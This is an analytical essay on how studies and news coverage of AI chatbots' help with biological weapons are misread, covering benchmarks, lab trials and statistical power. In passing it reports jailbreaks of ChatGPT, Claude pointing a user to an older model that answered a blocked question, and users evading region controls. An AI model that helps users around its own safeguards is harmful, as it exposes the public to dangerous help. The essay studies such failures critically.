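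Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications, some of which used them to justify the request for money. Unfounded authority can therefore help fund the next round of research, which may be relevant here because this field depended heavily on a few funders.

### The New York Times transcripts

The 2023 debate concerned models that few people would now call advanced. On 29 April 2026, The New York Times reported on newer models in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots described how to obtain, make and spread dangerous agents. The newspaper withheld the specifics.

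David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, had tested an unreleased model for a company he could not name. He said it had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Esvelt, who had conceived the classroom exercise and helped conceive the hackathon, provided other conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A third scientist, who remained anonymous, had received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google research tool. He thought they were partly inaccurate but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

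Relman knows the field, so an answer that surprised him is less likely to be one that anyone could have found in five minutes. But his surprise compares the model with one expert's expectations, not with what a novice could find with a search engine. The published account also omits how many conversations the scientists had and how often the chatbots refused. Those totals matter because a dozen bad answers would be a high rate in 20 attempts but a very low one in 20,000.

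The companies answered that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google said that its experts had found some of the material public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. The distinction is real, but the companies offered no comparison group for these conversations either. Saying that there is no meaningful increase is also a claim about uplift, and a transcript can't establish whether uplift is zero or large.

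The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus and compared the task to rebuilding a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people. The experts' concern was largely about trained users, whereas both MIT papers had concentrated on untrained people.

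The article also included the caveats that most experts considered a major biological catastrophe unlikely, and that some research had found chatbots help novices with certain laboratory skills but not much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. (The trials behind such statements come up later.) A reader who finished the article would have had a frightening but fairly balanced picture.

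The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, gives much less detail. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, keeps the chatbots' names and the fact that scientists received the instructions. It omits the companies' answers, the inaccuracies, the doubts about amateurs and the view that a catastrophe is unlikely. The title also uses the present tense, so it describes what chatbots do rather than what they told some scientists.

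The database separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it might. The entry classes the article as an incident and lists death and injury as the types of harm. The explanation, also AI-generated, calls the chatbots' plans "actionable", although the scientists and the companies disagreed about whether they were. It also relies on a case from India that the article mentions, in which police arrested a doctor accused of plotting an attack with a toxin. An investigator said the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. But the police arrested him while he was allegedly still preparing, and nobody has shown that he got further with the chatbot than he would have without it. The entry should have classed the article as a hazard. The OECD states on the page that entries don't represent its official views, but any count of incidents in the database will include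 this one.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

A company can also look for misuse in its own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes in 154 pages operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Anthropic warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Five of them concerned biology.

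*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of the five cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens to study them. In May, one researcher wanted help writing a grant application to work on the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful disease spread by mosquitoes. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Such research can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and a funding application looks much the same in either case.

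Anthropic's evidence about intent was that the scientists had evaded controls meant to keep out users in certain regions and had tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". This is reason for suspicion, but a scientist in a blocked country would have to evade the controls to use Claude for anything, and someone with a legitimate project might still disguise it to get past a filter. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld names, countries and the agents involved partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims.

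Anthropic claimed very little about Claude's effect. Elsewhere in the same document it defined uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is the right thing to measure, though it can't be measured from records of what users typed alone. Anthropic concluded that the biology cases were evidence that "state actors of concern" were associated with significant research of this kind and routinely evaded the company's controls. In words that Bettelheim and Owens quoted, it said the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases therefore show a failure of access control and a possible danger, but not that anyone was making a weapon or that Claude helped them to.

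News outlets varied widely in how much of this doubt they kept. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* faithfully described research that "could potentially aid" the development of weapons. The radio station WDBO was nearly as faithful, describing attempts at research that "could have led to biological weapons".

Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted Anthropic's phrase about uses that "could support biological weapons development", but the headline omits the "could". Anthropic shares the blame, because it had classified the cases as "biological misuse" before anyone knew whether they were misuse in the sense most readers would assume. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* also presents harmful intent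 as established. In the article, however, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" and said that nobody was announcing a wish to kill everybody.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* strayed furthest from the source. Its opening sentence refers to cases in which researchers "used the company's artificial intelligence models to develop biological weapons". This states as fact both a use that was only possible and an aim that was uncertain. It also omits that Anthropic had blocked or banned the people involved. All of these outlets were working from the same document in the same week, so the differences did not come from new evidence.

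### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations are still often the best tool for testing safeguards, and they need no comparison group for this. If a company says that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, one conversation in which the model helps disproves the claim, even if the same text is in a library.

Publicity can also help get safeguards fixed. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt told The New York Times. He said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to block discussion of a particular agricultural threat. When reporters tested this, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which answered. Anthropic said it offered older models deliberately because they were less likely to provide harmful information. The reporters also used a standard method to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, and it discussed details of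 a virus that Esvelt had used in a demonstration for the White House nearly three years earlier. A randomised trial could have measured uplift precisely and still missed both problems.

Demonstrations are also faster than trials. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and developers have usually replaced the model by the time researchers publish such a trial. If a capability is arriving quickly and the possible harm is enormous, it would be foolish to ignore every warning until a controlled study confirms it. A worrying demonstration is a good reason to strengthen safeguards at once, since that is cheap, and to pay for a trial. It's a much weaker reason for permanent restrictions that also deprive legitimate researchers of the model.

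The weight an early warning deserves depends on how often the same kind of test would have produced no warning. The 2023 auditor complained that no result of the MIT exercises could have shown that open models were safe. That is a little unfair, because chatbots that produced only nonsense would have been reassuring. But a reassuring result would presumably have gone unpublished, since Soice and colleagues explained that they published because they judged the results "concerning enough to warrant publication".

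## Test scores read as the ability to make a weapon

The biology exercises of 2023 lacked a comparison group. Researchers who build benchmarks can include one fairly easily by giving the same questions to human experts. But public accounts of these benchmarks often treat high scores as evidence of the ability to make a weapon, which is a different task from answering questions.

Many steps separate a correct answer from an attack. An attacker has to want to cause mass harm, know what to ask, get past the model's safeguards and notice when an answer is wrong. They have to get materials and a laboratory without attracting attention. They have to do the work by hand, check whether it succeeded and try again if it didn't. Then they have to make enough of the agent and release it. A model that gives good advice could help with several of these steps, but a test score doesn't show how much it would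 help, or which step stops most people.

### What "outperformed 94% of experts" means

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025, is probably the most widely quoted of these benchmarks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety did most of the work, developing 322 questions with 57 virologists. Many questions include images, and many are based on problems from the virologists' own experiments. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The team wanted questions that a search engine couldn't answer. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the target as knowledge found "not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations".

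The experts who took the test had doctorates in virology or were working towards them, according to eWeek. They answered only questions in their own specialties that they had not helped to write or review. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but could not consult language models or colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

The announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, adds that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts "when compared directly on question subsets within the experts' specialties". The researchers scored o3 on the same questions each expert was given, and o3 did better in 94% of these comparisons. The figure is not o3's accuracy, since o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. It also doesn't measure how large o3's lead was, because beating an expert by one question counts the same as beating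 them by ten. It covers only the virologists who took part, who were not a random sample of the profession.

The scoring also makes gaps look large. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets the mark only for picking out all the true ones. Suppose there are five statements and test-takers judge each one independently. Someone who is right about 74% of statements will get 22% of the questions right, and someone who is right about 85% will get 44%. So a much smaller difference in judgement can double the score. That difference may still matter, because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

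The 94% figure is out of date and now understates how well models do on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives OpenAI's latest model a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by spotting patterns in the answers. Another unreleased model that SecureBio tested in 2026 outperformed every expert. But the 61% comes from a version of the model with some of its biological safeguards switched off, and SecureBio left out any question the model refused. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge, which may be more than an ordinary user could get out of it.

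### How a written test became laboratory work

TIME broke the story with Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, although the test involved no laboratory work. The article gives both average scores and the form of the questions, so a careful reader could work out what the researchers had measured. But Chow also stated as fact that people with bad intentions can now get step-by-step guidance from AI models on making viruses. Earlier in the article, Chow had paraphrased the SecureBio scientist Seth Donoughe as saying only that a model might do this.

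Other accounts made the same substitution more briefly. eWeek wrote that AI had outperformed virologists in "specialized laboratory tasks". The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), does not mention a test in its title, although its AI-generated summary mentions "lab troubleshooting tests".

The VCT came up repeatedly at a US House of Representatives hearing in December 2025. Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave one of the more faithful accounts. In the written testimony *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) described the VCT as a benchmark of virology knowledge on which some models "now outperform expert virologists". Pannu omitted the scores and the time limit but correctly identified what the benchmark tests, and also told the committee that models did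 not yet beat experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions.

The boldest claims came from people who had helped to run the test. Their guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), puts o3 at the 95th percentile of experts and asserts that publicly available models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have the relevant skills, and that language models now offer those skills to hundreds of millions of people.

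With 300 virologists and 300 million users, the number of capable people would grow about a millionfold if the models made every user as capable as a virologist, about a thousandfold if they did this for one user in a thousand, and twofold if they did it for one in a million. The VCT can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't test users. The calculation also assumes that skill is the only obstacle and that users are as likely as virologists to want an attack. The commentary concedes that no freely available model could create and release a virus for a user without expertise. But the test doesn't support the commentary's later statement, "We have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk."

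SecureBio's *2025 in Review* is more cautious, saying it remains "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Most of the news stories could easily have included this caveat.

### Giving the models to novices

Testing people instead of models is a good way to narrow the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (*In silico* means done on a computer.) Some of the team had also worked on the VCT. Participants attempted tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, with either several language models or the internet only. They had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

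Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, and most of them worked on one task in one condition. The written results therefore depend on only ten people, although each answered many questions.

People with models did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for the internet-only group and 22.2% for the experts. On a similar test about human pathogens they scored 41.3%, against 10.4% for the internet-only group and 31.0% for the experts. The two groups did not differ significantly on the eighth benchmark, a long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so a model had less to add, and they had accidentally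 left out part of the instructions.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores existed, but the novices could spend three to six times as long on a question. The extra time alone doesn't explain the result, since novices without models had the same 90 minutes and answered only one VCT question in twenty correctly. But nobody knows how the experts would have done with 90 minutes, or with a model.

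The models often scored higher alone than people did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while people with access to several models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. People clearly beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few of them had found its questions posted in full online, so this exception is weak evidence.

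A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with the model. In the introduction to their paper, Zhang and colleagues described the VCT as showing that a model outperformed experts in "providing practical assistance". But the VCT measured answers, and their own study shows that users can fail to get the full benefit of a model's answers. This gap may not be permanent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some could have improved by copying the models' answers. People may also need to do less of the work themselves as models carry out longer tasks alone.

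Zhang and colleagues used a language model to read participants' comments, and for 89.6% of participants it found no sign of difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards. The paper's abstract says that these participants "reported little difficulty". But participants chose what to write about, and the suggested topics did not mention safeguards. Not mentioning a problem is weaker evidence than reporting that there wasn't one, especially as about a quarter of participants with access to models mentioned at least one refusal.

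### What four times the accuracy says about risk

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeated the figure as a ratio of accuracies. But the body of Zhang and colleagues' paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. It gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and over 17% with them, which makes novices with models about three and a half times as accurate.

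An odds ratio of 4.16 raises accuracy from 5% to about 18%, but it would raise 50% to only 81%. Starting from 5%, the interval implies an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with a model. The models almost certainly helped on these tasks, though the size of the benefit is fairly uncertain. Even with help, the average novice failed more than four out of five difficult problems.

The accuracy ratio alone can't show whether the risk rises by a factor of four, by much more or hardly at all. Suppose a project requires someone to solve three such problems, each independently and at the first attempt. Their chance of solving all three is about 1 in 8,000 with only the internet and about 1 in 200 with a model, roughly 39 times as high. But if the same person can't get the materials, their chance of success is zero with or without the model. A real attacker could also try again, ask a friend or choose an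 easier project.

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues wrote cautiously that models "may be materially lowering" a barrier to biological weapons. They called how their results translate to physical laboratories an urgent and open question. Hong and colleagues, who ran the large laboratory trial, found no significant improvement on their main outcome.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Sceptics argue that people might do well on a computer and badly in a laboratory because much scientific skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. According to the series introduction to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, assessments of AI risk omit muscle memory and the senses, which researchers develop through hands-on mentorship and not by "reading the entire internet". Written instructions also leave out a lot. Equipment, reagents and even the water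 differ between laboratories, so a procedure that works in one may fail in another until somebody adapts it.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) urged governments to develop tests with proper controls and realistic conditions, and not to rely on or mandate assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor".

SecureBio answered the tacit-knowledge argument in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues. The paper argued that critics lump together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. A written test can measure only some of these skills.

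| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it | Can a written test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling equipment | Days with supervision, weeks without | No |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Barely |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Partly |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Partly |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Partly, and the VCT tries to |

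Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier. But they say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that it is unwise to rely on people lacking them. As evidence that many people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition.

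These numbers show that basic laboratory skill is common, but not that a person can acquire it alone and in secret, because students have teachers, equipped laboratories and other people's mistakes to learn from. The figures also leave out students who gave up before finishing their degrees. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which outsiders can't easily check because the supporting detail would be dangerous to publish. The claim shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it rests on the judgement of experienced scientists rather than on measurement.

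The sceptics' argument also has gaps. They say little about the many people who already have laboratory training. They also treat tacit knowledge as something a model can't have, while VCT results suggest that models have absorbed at least some of what scientists used to pass on by word of mouth. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that written tests don't measure physical skill, but doubted that virologists regard it as much more important than other obstacles. They thought the tests barely covered another obstacle, access to laboratories and equipment.

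If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough, their argument also weakens the alarming reading of the VCT. An attacker would have less need of a model that can solve rare and difficult problems, so a high score would indicate less added risk. The danger would be considerable with or without AI, and something else, such as a lack of intent or materials, would have to explain why attacks are so rare. A high score matters most if the need for expert troubleshooting holds attackers back. Jia and colleagues left the question of how AI changes these barriers to a later article.

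The virus researcher Jason Kaelber (2026) argued in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that specialised AI tools already let moderately skilled people do some design work better than experts, but that people still need the biology supply chain. If so, a chatbot's score on a virology test measures neither the tools that matter most nor the remaining obstacle, which is access to that supply chain.

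The tests are still useful because, as Ho and Berg pointed out, a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, although a high score is ambiguous. They concluded that the tests did not strongly show that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but made the possibility plausible enough to justify precautions. Laboratories base some safeguard decisions on such scores. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance, and today's leading models no longer score low.

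Two newer tests come closer to laboratory work, though neither requires anyone to handle a real sample. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. It uses raw data because images chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than what researchers usually see. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a test in which a model carries out part of a laboratory workflow in simulation, using harmless organisms.

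Trials in real laboratories measure how much a model helps people do the work, but they can cost millions of dollars, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands to develop a benchmark. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes recording where participants in a laboratory trial failed or succeeded with a model's help, then checking whether benchmark questions about the same problems predict those outcomes. If they do, a cheap test could give a rough estimate of how much each new model would help. The article describes the link between test performance and potential harm as currently "poorly understood".

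## Null results read as proof of safety

Even when researchers compare people with and without a model, they often get a null result. It's easy to misread this as showing that the model made no difference, and then that the model is safe. A small trial will usually miss a real but moderate effect, and a trial that tests written plans or answers doesn't measure the risk of an attack.

Both misreadings were common in early 2024, after OpenAI and the American policy research organisation RAND published null results within a week of each other.

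### Twelve teams at RAND

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one with only the internet and two with a language model as well. RAND tested two models and didn't name them. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts scored the written plans from 1, for a plan that could not work, to 9, for a flawless one.

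Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The *P* value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. This is some evidence against a big effect, because the average plan would still have had several flaws if it had scored 0.8 points higher.

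Scores varied much more between teams than between the two conditions, with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues also tested three extra teams with access to a model. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was good at getting round a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the best of all 15, although it seems to have owed this mostly to careful reading of scientific papers. With so few teams, differences like these don't average out. Only four teams in the main comparison had no model, and one of those spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario.

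One of the models also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested models with their safeguards on, and doesn't show how much they could have helped without them. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that unconvincing role-play or the design of the exercise could have produced a null result even if the models had been dangerous.

The claim became stronger as it was repeated. Mouton and colleagues wrote in their key findings that they had found no significant difference "in the viability of plans". They also made the stronger claim that planning an attack was currently beyond the models' abilities. RAND's catalogue summary made a claim about the attack itself, that using the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". According to DailyAI, the press release's title included "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk". "Measurably"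 is defensible on a very literal reading, but nobody had measured the risk of an attack.

Mouton and colleagues also had another reason to think that biological attacks are hard. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, only 36, or about 0.017%, used a biological weapon. (They mistakenly printed 0.0001%.) This is useful evidence about the danger before language models were widely available, but it doesn't show what the models add.

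"RAND found no risk" is also a poor summary because some researchers at RAND have drawn a very different conclusion from other evidence. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey warned in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed assessments may create "a false sense of security". They challenged the importance of tacit knowledge using historical cases, including a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Their argument doesn't overturn the 2024 result, since a case study can't measure uplift either.

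### OpenAI's trial and its footnote

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

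Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the differences were not statistically significant.

Whether the differences OpenAI found were significant depends on how it corrected for multiple comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will appear significant by chance. With 50 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, that chance is 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, a difference needed a *P* value below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI said in a footnote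 that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. The footnote doesn't make clear whether this applied to the biologists, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI shouldn't have corrected for multiple comparisons. He wrote that the correction suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether people with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers. He also pointed out that failing to find an effect can't prove there is none, especially with 25 people in each group.

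Marcus was right about the second point, and probably about the first. His objection to the correction is strongest if OpenAI chose accuracy as its main measure in advance. If OpenAI would have been just as ready to announce a gain in completeness or speed, it needed some kind of correction.

Marcus also made some weak arguments. He noted that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it, and suggested that those with GPT-4 could be four times as likely to succeed. But a difference of three people can easily be luck (the one-sided *P* value is about 0.17), and Marcus had picked this comparison from ten. He also observed that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins landing the same way up. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists,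 it would tend to do better on all of them.

OpenAI itself listed the sample size as a limitation of the trial, saying it allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also warned that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of "at most a mild uplift", because a trial that can detect only very large effects can't show that the true effect is no more than mild.

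OpenAI similarly overstated RAND's null result when it wrote that Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time". They had scored the quality of plans, not access to information, and had found no significant difference between very small groups.

### How the press reported OpenAI's result

According to Marcus, Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. This kept the words "at most" but turned a mild improvement in the accuracy of written answers into a slight risk. The headline of Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, made a similar change, since nobody in the trial had tried to create anything. Gizmodo mocked the announcement, telling readers that OpenAI wanted them to know "you're fine… probably!"

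The headline *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* presented a small improvement as a small chance of improvement. If a model helps nearly everyone a little, the chance that it helps is high. The article itself overstated the evidence that GPT-4 helped. It reported that, according to OpenAI's footnote, GPT-4 had given all participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy, but omitted that this held only without the correction for multiple comparisons.

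*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is the clearest case of a null result read as safety. It correctly reports that the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 were not statistically significant. But it opens by saying that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk", and later calls the study "a welcome antidote" to alarmism, saying it showed that GPT-4 was no more likely than web search to help build a weapon. People with GPT-4 did somewhat better in the study, and the only reason to dismiss that difference was that it wasn't statistically significant, in a trial that couldn't have detected a moderate effect.

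Walsh (2024) gave a much better account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Walsh explained that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants, and that both organisations may have overstated their results, because one had tested planning and the other had tested access to information. Since the results were reassuring, overstating them would mean understating the risk. Walsh recommended using the two studies as a guide to designing better ones.

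### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025, was better in several ways. Participants did physical laboratory work and had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. They worked with low-risk materials on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work, so they had to find suitable methods and choose the right materials themselves.

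Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The *P* value of 0.759 means that if the models made no difference and nine people succeeded in total, the AI group would include at least four of them about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that the models were useless.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by the team, gives the results for each task:

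| Task | Success with AI and the internet | Success with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (*P* = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the others (*P* = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving people out for poor attendance partly undoes the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues, unlike OpenAI, did not correct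 for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required *P* below 0.0125.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main outcome's interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these are far from 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

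The trial found no significant effect on the outcome that mattered most, but it found several signs of a modest benefit. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but came with "a modest performance benefit". Both parts are slightly too firm, because the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial increase.

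In its post, Active Site explains the uncertainty more fully. It describes a "positive trend" that was not statistically significant, and warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and a headline writer would have reported that AI helped instead of hurt.

One of the researchers also wrote about the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The result surprised many experts, and several people revised their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". But the researcher warned that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in real situations, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. The researcher concluded that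 trials can't be the only basis for judging risk. Lowering an estimate a little is a reasonable response to a null result from a trial of this size.

Others wrote as if the trial had settled the matter one way or the other. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives the result for the most favourable of the three core tasks and omits the 55% who succeeded without AI. A reader could easily conclude that AI had taught two thirds of the novices to grow cells. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later published a reanalysis under the title *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which presupposes that there was no uplift.

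### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When they compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, as in the trial, and 22% would succeed with AI, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.062 + 0.172), or about 1.83, and the denominator is 0.154 squared, or about 0.0237. The result is about 77 people per group, almost exactly what Active Site had.

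The table repeats the calculation for other effects. The figures are approximate because the formula is less accurate when successes are rare.

| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 77 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.42 times | 1,500 | 9% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 320 | 28% |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 77 | 80% |
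| 33% | 5 times | 32 | 99% |

If AI had doubled novices' chance of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have returned a null result about seven times in ten. If AI had multiplied that chance by 1.42, as Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the trial would have missed the effect nine times in ten.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit but does so more easily. This lowers the 22% to about 20%, still three times the 6.6% rate without AI. Their own calculation after the trial gave similar figures. They had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2) and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

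Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power with a one-sided test. The calculation was correct, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests and experts had suggested. The internet group succeeded at only about a third of the expected rate, so even doubling that rate would have added only a handful of successes. Hong and colleagues stated in the paper that the trial was underpowered.

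The null result is still evidence against a large effect. The trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggested as an example of an effect worth worrying about. Now that the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than the power calculation, and its upper limit of 2.62 makes even a tripling unlikely for these novices, tasks and models. But the trial can't show whether AI doubled their chances or had no effect.

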